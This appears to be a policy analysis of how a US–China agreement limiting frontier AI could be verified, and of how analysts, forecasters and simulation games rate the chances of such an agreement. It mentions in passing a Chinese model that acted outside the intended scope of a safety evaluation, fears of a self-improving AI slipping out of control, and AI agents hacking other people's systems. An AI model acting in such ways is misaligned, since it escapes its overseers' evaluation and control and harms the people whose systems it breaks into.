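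A smuggling case shows how someone might fool inspectors. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly replaced the missing servers with dummies that had genuine-looking labels and serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works. Video inspections cost less, but AI can now fake live video.

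Inspectors also have to know where to go. The International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's nuclear weapons program before 1991, partly because it concentrated on the sites Iraq had declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no country has used that right.

### Devices that record what chips do

To learn what chips are computing, inspectors would need equipment on or beside them. Baker and colleagues describe three options: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors such as power meters. The developer declares all its work, and inspectors rerun a random sample on computers they trust to see whether the results match. They then compare the declared total with what the sensors recorded. If the declared work accounts for all the computing, the chips had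 no capacity left for a secret training run.

These devices would have access to the most valuable secrets in the industry, including the models themselves. Under the proposal, the developer would protect these secrets by handing over only cryptographic commitments, and any closer examination would happen inside the neutral data center. Small violations could still go undetected within the sensors' margin of error. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to log all data entering and leaving a cluster, but it does not cover the separate problem of undeclared chips.

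China would have particular reason to distrust features built into American chips. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They prefer separate devices that are simple enough for both countries to inspect, or to make together in older factories. They think engineers might build these within months. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both the chip features and the separate devices until research has made substantial progress.

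Work on verification equipment is still at an early stage. Amodo, a hardware firm that builds this equipment, describes a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia H200s in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. A partner company, Lucid Computing, has wired up racks of H100 servers for attack by a government-funded team, which will publish its failures as well as its successes. A treaty would need equipment that works across hundreds of thousands of chips, even when a state tries to defeat it.

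### Interviews, whistleblowers and spies

Baker and colleagues' remaining three layers of verification rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These methods can reveal any kind of violation, including hidden sites, and governments could set them up quickly. The risk of exposing secrets depends on how narrow the questions are, because an engineer who describes a violation may also describe how the model works.

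Nobody knows how well whistleblower programs would work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the American financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It also suggests asylum for informants and their families. A Chinese engineer who reported a state project to foreigners would take a much greater risk than a bank employee in New York, and so would an American who reported a classified program. Lie detectors wouldn't settle doubtful cases, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

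Scher estimates that the researchers who matter number in the thousands or tens of thousands, so there are few people to watch. But AI systems are taking over more of their work, and a secret project that needs fewer people has fewer potential informants.

### How a limit on chips loses its hold

Researchers get more out of each chip every year, so the treaty's members would have to keep lowering the limit and looking for ever smaller sites. Harack and colleagues also plan for the possibility that developers will learn to train large models efficiently across many scattered data centers, none of which would look suspicious on its own.

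The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well. But earlier work cited by Scher found that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He knows of no way to reliably find every cluster that small. His 28 suggested checks include AI programs that search companies' code for forbidden work, and full-time auditors like those the United States has stationed at its nuclear plants since 1978. Those checks would work better on known companies than on secret projects, and would put foreign auditors inside firms such as OpenAI and DeepSeek.

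A cheat could also get around the limit by improving a model that already exists. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, four times the level at which the draft bans training. The draft sets a lower limit of 10²³ for such further training, but 16 H100s, which anyone could keep unmonitored, would reach it in about six months. MacCarthy and Schonander note that users can modify open models without the developer's knowledge. A country that stole a rival's best model would skip most of the training, and counting its chips would not reveal the theft.

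A pause also becomes harder to sustain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop advancing their AI while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. The longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that secretly restarts can catch up with the frozen frontier, and the less time the other has to respond. Deterring cheating then requires more monitoring, and the agreement holds only while that monitoring costs no more than either country gains from the agreement.

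In Gan's example, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years later. The agreement stops being worthwhile in month 19, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement worthwhile until month 32, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest how hard it would be to sustain the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed. A cap on chip production, which the draft treaty includes, would slow the fall in catch-up time. But Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the security risk of letting a rival carry out inspections.

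Even perfect verification can only warn each side that the other has stopped complying. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, which opposes signing anything, cites the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty's limits on battleships. Battleships are easy to count, but Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving, and the limits lapsed two years later. The other navies at least knew that new battleships would take years to build.

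### What a first joint trial could test

The two governments could test some of these methods before agreeing to any limits. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured the same two nuclear explosions, one in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan, to compare ways of checking a 1974 treaty that limited the size of underground tests. The treaty took effect in 1990. Both Amodo and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cite this Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent for rivals developing verification together.

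An AI version could use one small cluster at a neutral site, with an open model and chips that both countries can already buy, so neither side would risk its secrets. Each country would attach its own taps and power meters. Amodo lists claims that such equipment might check, including that the chips are only running a model, not training one, and that the model is the one that passed its tests. One team would try to hide a training run and the other would try to catch it, then they would swap roles. The results would give a first real estimate of the detection rate, to replace the invented one in the payoff example above. A separate team could try to steal the model through the monitoring equipment, since neither country would accept a device that leaks.

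The same exercise could include a practice report over the incident channel. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a similar proposal from a Chinese expert, who suggests joint or parallel exercises on AI risks and technical exchanges on safety testing. The expert considers a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic.

A trial of this kind would not show whether either country could find a hidden data center. Testing that would require each to conceal a cluster of an agreed size and let the other search for it. Intelligence agencies would probably object, because the rival would learn how good their methods are if the search succeeded and how much it could hide if the search failed.

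## How do analysts rate the chances of a joint framework?

Most analysts don't expect Washington and Beijing to go as far as a joint trial of monitoring equipment any time soon. Almost none of those who have published an assessment this year think Trump and Xi will agree to limit the development of frontier AI. Many think the two could cooperate on something narrower, but they disagree about what it should be and whether it would matter.

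### What the judgments rest on

Analysts weigh much the same conditions, starting with whether both governments believe in the danger. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, thinks they have moved closer on this. Singer points out that the Shanghai AI Laboratory now runs its own tests for extreme risks, and that a cofounder of Anthropic found the results similar to his company's. China has since had its own cause for concern. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, among those that acted outside the intended scope of a safety evaluation this year.

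The two governments may still mean different things by danger. *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) gives short forecasts written for CEPA, a Washington think tank, before the September summit. One contributor, Kevin Allison, expected little because Beijing's overriding concern is to protect the Party. His colleague Emily Otto saw common ground in the fear of losing control. She thought either government would frantically try to stop a self-improving AI that began to carry out its instructions in a catastrophic way.

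In The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable*, Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argues that AI agents breaking into other people's systems are reason enough for the US and China to cooperate, whatever either side believes about superintelligence.

The relative position of the United States and China in AI also matters, though analysts draw opposite conclusions from it. Bessent said in May that the United States could talk because it was ahead. ORF Middle East, a think tank, replied that a lead can shrink or reverse, and that cooperation which depends on a lead will change with it.

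Verification is another obstacle. In September, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, contrasted AI with the Cold War, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). His objection is strong against a cap on training but weak against an exchange of testing methods, which would need little verification.

Many doubt that AI talks could survive a dispute about something else. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China broke off climate talks with the United States. *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* reports that American diplomats cite this as an example of Beijing using dialogue for political gain. China also suspended a military hotline that month. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to reopen it but have made limited use of it since,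 according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. If an AI incident channel also closed during disputes over Taiwan, it would be unavailable when the two governments were most likely to misread an accident as an attack.

The United States and China have taken some steps to repair military relations. Defense officials from both countries held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and the two governments have agreed to finish preparing a memorandum on the subject. If the memorandum keeps communication open during a dispute, the governments could use its terms for the AI channel.

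Talks also need officials with the authority to hold them. Days before the September summit, the US and China had not agreed on a working-level agenda for AI or on who should take part in the discussions, according to consultants cited in Mint's *AI Is the real drama of the Trump-Xi talks*.

Analysts disagree about timing. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, an essay from the University of California San Diego, counts only about two dozen frontier labs in the two countries. It argues that governments can still coordinate rules for so few labs, but will lose the chance as commercial ties spread. In May, NCAFP advised a slower pace, preferring small steps in areas of low sensitivity to "big, flashy deals" that could make the relationship more precarious under the next administration. If both are right, a deal made quickly enough to matter would also be the kind that a successor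 is most tempted to drop.

### Why the Geneva talks failed

The failure of the first official talks, in May 2024, has influenced most of the later proposals. According to Singer, the talks failed because the two delegations wanted to discuss different things. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted to get export controls lifted.

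Neither delegation could have addressed what the other wanted to discuss, because an engineer has no power to relax a chip rule and a diplomat can't explain how a laboratory tests whether a model can help with biological weapons. Singer's account also fits what the two governments said afterward, when the Americans complained about misuse of AI and the Chinese about restrictions on their industry.

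Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now heads the advocacy group AI Policy Network, writes in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that Geneva produced nothing "because there was no leverage". This explanation is harder to accept, because American export controls had been in force since October 2022 and were what the Chinese had come to talk about. The Biden administration had leverage but would not trade it for promises about safety, and neither Singer nor Beall wants Trump to make that trade.

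The choice of delegates may also have reflected the government's aims. A government that sees AI talks mainly as a chance to protest about chips will send people who are good at that, and asking it to send scientists next time won't change its aims. Singer believes China's aims have changed since 2024, because it now invests more in safety.

The September talks suggest that he is at least partly right. Export controls on advanced chips were not on the summit's agenda, according to The Business Times' *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?*, and the two sides still agreed on a dialogue. It is less clear who will do the technical work. Bessent and He Lifeng, who led the preparations, are economic officials and would need a lot of help to compare methods of testing a model.

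### Narrow talks, a floor or a ban

Singer wants the Dialogue to begin with testing. Unlike crash tests for cars, safety tests for AI are new and mostly unstandardized, and they are harder to design because models change after release. The two sides could compare how they organize red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the flaw. They should not share the methods they use to make models disclose sensitive data, or specialized knowledge in fields such as biology. AI companies would help American officials decide what to withhold, since they know best which details would reveal secrets.

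Singer's Carnegie colleague Sheehan has an even more modest goal. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own AI for its own security, regardless of what the other does. Binding agreements would be a bonus. Sheehan would share a safety technique even with an adversary if it made a model, say, 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

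He also thinks that talks can be informative without trust. American officials needn't believe Chinese officials who may say they take a risk very seriously, but after a few hours of detailed questions it is often obvious whether the other side has thought about the problem. In the stag hunt described earlier, that would help each leader estimate how likely his rival is to show restraint, though talks could lower that estimate as well as raise it.

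The parallel approach works only for precautions that a country would take alone, such as testing for biological weapons. A country wouldn't slow down alone. Reddy notes that companies can't slow down because of other companies, and countries can't because of other countries. Sheehan concedes that his approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

MacCarthy and Schonander, whose proposal is similar, allow that such talks could lead to mutual understandings like the Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

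Beall's proposal is more combative. He went to China as a skeptic of broad cooperation, and told a Chinese counterpart in Beijing that the superpowers had needed more than a decade to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban crisis. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied. Beall proposes a "competition floor", above which the United States would compete without restraint on models, chips and standards, and would tighten its export controls. The two countries would coordinate below that floor on weaponization and runaway AI, which threaten both. In May he asked the presidents for a single sentence acknowledging shared risk, and for one official on each side with the power to build the rest.

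It is easier to win support in Washington for a floor than for a treaty because hawks would give up almost nothing, but deciding where to set the floor is difficult. Beall himself says that Anthropic's Mythos is a national security capability, not a commercial product, and that the next model will be more capable still. The same training run could therefore belong above the floor as competition and below it as a danger. The deal would be narrow if the counterparts put only misuse and accidents below the floor, and close to a ban if they also put the training of dangerous models there.

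Jason Hausenloy makes the same division but draws the line in a very different place. His article for RealClearWire cites Beall's testimony to Congress that there are two AI races, one for ordinary applications and one for superintelligence. Hausenloy would let the first continue and stop the second. He points out that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has wished he had ten years to work out the safety problems, and that a ban would provide that time. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues details what such a ban would involve.

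Before the September summit, Amodei described the longer-term goal as the US and China "working together to put a speed limit on the rate of AI progress", and said it would likely be very difficult.

A conditional treaty would fall between the floor and the ban. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* suggests that Trump and Xi sign one now that restricts AI development only if models come too close to being able to cause global threats. A network of AI safety institutes, enlarged to include China, would judge whether a model was safe. Leaders might find it easier to accept a limit that doesn't restrict them when they sign. But the institutes would have to recognize in time that a model had reached the threshold, and the leading country would have to accept restrictions just when it seemed about to win.

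Reddy ranks incident notification as the most feasible option. Common evaluation methods come second, including an agreed threshold for dangerous hacking ability and an agreed way to test sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers run risky models. His third option is to regulate access by requiring companies to check the identity of anyone who uses a model with strong hacking skills, much as banks check their customers. OpenAI and Anthropic already do something similar with their most capable cyber models. Chinese officials have discussed restricting overseas access to advanced Chinese models, but identity checks can't control who uses a model that people have already downloaded.

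### Chips in exchange for safety

Carnegie's two analysts, Singer and Sheehan, both oppose loosening US chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety, a trade that campaigners for a larger bargain sometimes suggest. Singer says Washington should refuse it in 2026, as it did in 2024, and considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. Sheehan argues that safety work requires sustained effort on a problem that keeps changing, and that a government doing it as a half-hearted concession would do it badly. If Chinese officials want to discuss only chips, he would have the Americans walk away.

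The order of steps is also a problem, much as it was with the Baruch Plan. China could drop a safety promise at any time, even after installing chips that the United States can't take back. Delivering the chips in stages would reduce that risk, provided American officials could tell whether China was keeping its promise.

*Contours of a US-China Tech Grand Bargain*, a 2025 essay, argued that such a bargain was no longer inconceivable, given how Trump talks about Xi and China. The Business Times, however, argues that AI won't fit into one. The two governments can trade tariffs and rare earths, it says, but not AI capability, because both think it determines their relative power.

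In practice, Trump has allowed chip sales without asking for AI safety commitments in return. ORF Middle East observed that in May the leaders put off questions about how companies should build and test frontier AI, while Washington cleared sales of Nvidia's H200. By November the H200 gave Trump little leverage. Udinmwen reports that Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders from the Chinese", who were trying to build their own chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would give Trump more leverage, but he told Fox News that he might allow their sale in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

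These objections are persuasive for a narrow deal, which does not require concessions on chips. They are weaker for a broad deal, because Beijing is very unlikely to accept a common cap on computing power while the chip controls stay in place.

### What the sceptics expect

Some analysts think China wants an agreement for the wrong reasons. NIPP (2026), a defense think tank in Virginia, argued in July that Beijing favors AI arms control because it intends to cheat. NIPP expects American companies to more or less obey the rules, because courts enforce treaties at home, and the Chinese Communist Party to make sure Chinese companies do not. It compares this to German conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements. NIPP also argues that Beijing favors limits because China is behind in several critical areas, so they would hold back the United States more.

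Tong Zhao, a Carnegie specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, also starts from China's weaker position but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *MAD problem*, he says that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart, partly because they fear lasting second-tier status.

The two views are compatible if they concern different treaties. A country that is behind might welcome vague limits that slow the leader but distrust strict ones that keep it behind, so under both views China would resist intrusive inspection today. No American government has offered a well-inspected agreement that would still leave China room to catch up. Zhao's reasoning suggests China might accept one, while NIPP's suggests it would refuse.

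Each side also suspects the other of wanting its secrets. Washington accuses Chinese companies of distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one, and Allison thought the dispute could harm the September talks. In China, some fear that requests for safety data are a ruse to obtain technology. Singer's rules on what not to share are meant to address this problem, though officials would find them easier to follow in their talks than curious engineers would.

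Analysts with a milder view expect the two countries to talk but not to restrain themselves. Elly Rostoum of CEPA saw little interest on either side in working together on cybersecurity, and noted that a mid-2010s agreement to stop hacking each other was "pretty much gone now". This suggests that even a narrow deal needs continued work after it is signed.

Some Chinese commentators have a similar doubt. Before Xi's visit, an account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could start only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies. The former ambassador Cui Tiankai was more favorable to talks and told a Beijing security forum that the two countries should go ahead and build up a dialogue on AI. The Chinese government's actions were closer to Cui's view, since the first session under Trump took place before American companies had signed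 even their voluntary accord.

### The proposals side by side

The table orders the proposals roughly by how much they would require. The consent column is based on the assumption that limiting what American companies may build would need a treaty or a new law.

| Proposal | What the two countries would do | Ease of checking | Who would have to consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Warn each other of serious AI incidents | Partial, since foreign victims can compare accounts but laboratory accidents can stay hidden | Both presidents, and companies that must report to them |
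| Talks on testing, or safety in parallel | Compare methods while each keeps its own rules | Little to check | Officials, and the companies that supply the expertise |
| Competition floor | Acknowledge shared risks and name officials to coordinate on them | Depends on what lies below the floor | Both presidents, and Congress if the floor restricts companies |
| Access rules | Make companies identify the users of models with strong hacking skills | Feasible for models on company servers, impossible for downloaded ones | Regulators or legislators in both countries |
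| Chips for safety promises | The United States loosens controls and China promises stronger safeguards | Easy for chip sales, hard for safeguards | Both presidents, though Congress could block the sales |
| Conditional treaty | Stop unsafe models once they approach a dangerous threshold | Hard, because outsiders must test models before release | Xi, Trump, and the Senate or both chambers of Congress |
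| Ban on superintelligence | Halt large training runs and dangerous research | Hardest, because one hidden site could defeat it | The same, and in time the countries that make chips and chipmaking tools |

Trades further down the table are mostly harder both to check and to get approved. Chip sales are the exception. Trump can license them without a vote and anyone can count them, but both Carnegie analysts consider that trade worse than several harder ones.

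### How the forecasts turned out

The forecasts for Xi's visit in September were modest, and most of them were right. Ten days beforehand, the Atlantic Council published *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose full title adds that they shouldn't be counted out either. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, considered a sweeping agreement unlikely but saw a possible opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. For the German Marshall Fund, Dylan Welch recommended low but not zero expectations, since talks could lay a foundation for more serious coordination later. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thought a formal agreement might be near impossible, and that the presidents only needed to create political space by acknowledging the risks.

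Allison came closest to predicting the outcome. On 21 September he wrote that the best one could hope for was "a working group, hotline, or framework for future talks". Within five days the two governments had announced a dialogue and an incident channel, which matched his best case, at least on paper.

Predictions that ruled out any agreement were less accurate. *Don't Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a former Trump official who told Politico, "There isn't a deal to be had on AI." That is still correct if a deal means limits on development, but it was out of date by the weekend if a deal includes a promise to report accidents. Rostoum's doubts about cybersecurity remain unresolved, because the incident channel would deal largely with hacking and nobody has announced that it works.

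The proposals made in May have had mixed results. Singer wanted the presidents to start talking about testing that week, but the first session came four months later. In November Bessent was still saying he expected an exchange on testing, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), and neither government has described one since. Beall got neither the sentence nor the counterparts he had proposed in May. The September texts mention "risks and benefits" without saying that the two countries share the risks. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), a discussion among eight China specialists, noted in its introduction that the summit had launched the dialogue but left technology competition and Taiwan unresolved.

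The outcome in November is harder to judge. Human control of military decisions and "joint guardrails" would both exceed Allison's best case if the governments wrote them down. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi wanted moderate AI regulation for safety and would work on it together, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. But Guo Shan of Hutong Research thought the chance of talks on AI safety had probably narrowed since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. In early December there was still no text on guardrails and no announced session of technical experts, so the evidence favored her view.

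"Little agreement" has been a safe prediction for every US–China meeting on AI since Geneva, and a forecaster who repeated it without reading the news would have done nearly as well as the experts. Allison and Reddy deserve more credit because they predicted which small steps were most likely. But even their success is weak evidence about whether a broad deal could follow by 2028, because forecasters have only had the chance to be right about small steps.

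### Odds from forecasting platforms

The forecasting site Metaculus combines its users' estimates of how likely future events are. As of June 2026, 144 forecasters there gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. That deadline falls three weeks before the end of Trump's term, so the figure is roughly the estimated chance that he will make a broad deal.

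The summits since June probably shouldn't change the 9% estimate much. Suppose, for illustration, that a dialogue like September's was certain in futures that lead to a broad deal and 60% likely in the others. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, then raises the estimate from 9% to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.6 × 0.91), or about 14%. Now suppose that Trump's refusal to put the brakes on AI was 50% likely in futures with a deal and 90% likely in those without. The estimate then falls to about 8%. Someone who thinks the dialogue was less likely in futures without a deal, or that Trump's words mean little, will get a higher number.

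Older forecasting questions cover treaties in general. In July 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) gave a 19% chance that both countries would be party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040. These odds are higher than 9% partly because a treaty that only monitored AI would count. They imply a yearly chance of 4–5% until 2030 and about 3% after that, so the forecasters seem to have thought this decade a somewhat better time for a treaty than the next.

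In December 2024, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* showed a 35% chance that such a treaty would be signed by 2030, whether or not it was ratified. The difficulty of ratification may explain part of the gap between 35% and 19%. But Trump took office between the two dates, and the figures can't show how much of the gap is due to him.

Forecasts from very small markets deserve little weight. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) shows a 25% chance that the official dialogue will commit to a shared safety test by the end of 2027, but nobody had traded on the question, so the figure doesn't reflect any trader's judgment. An automated forecast on the same page gives 7%. The question's rules are still useful because they accept near-identical statements that the two governments publish separately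 within a day. The governments announced September's results in roughly this way, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Negotiators could use the same form again and would need to add only the name of a test and its thresholds.

Another Manifold market put the chance of an enforced moratorium on frontier AI by the end of 2033 at 23%. That looks high, because the older Metaculus figures imply a chance of somewhat under 30% by then for a treaty that might only monitor AI, and an enforced moratorium is much more demanding. The 23% is also weak evidence, since the market had only nine traders, who were betting play money.

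Questions about single measures may be more useful to a negotiator than any of these. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a project in which professional forecasters answered questions about individual US–China confidence-building measures, small steps that make each side's conduct easier to predict. A similar exercise on the items in the table above would help officials decide where to begin.

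### What happens in simulation games

Some researchers study the AI race through role-play instead of estimating its outcome. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, players act as the American and Chinese governments and AI companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They choose which policies and research to pursue over several rounds as their AI grows more capable. The facilitators have reviewed 43 games they ran over four years.

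International agreements came up repeatedly in these games, as did doubts about whether they would hold. Good endings almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete. Prospects were best when players recognized the size of the problem early, built trust over a long period and then made agreements with robust verification. Stolen models and unexpected crises could change the outcome of a race that had seemed settled.

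These are patterns the facilitators noticed, so they can't be turned into odds that Trump and Xi will agree on a joint framework. People who run an exercise about AI risk may be quick to notice the value of cooperation, and those who sign up to play may be unusually worried about the technology. Players also don't have to win over 67 senators, as a US president might to get a treaty approved.

The order of events is the more useful finding, because it conflicts with a common expectation that leaders will act only after a disaster. In the games, players who waited for a crisis had less time to build the trust and verification that an agreement needed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council expects leaders to wait in the case of military AI. He told VOA that fatal mistakes would happen repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", and he wants the United States and China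 to work out concrete scenarios before then. Trump and Xi have had several warnings this year, and their main joint response so far is an incident channel that exists only on paper.
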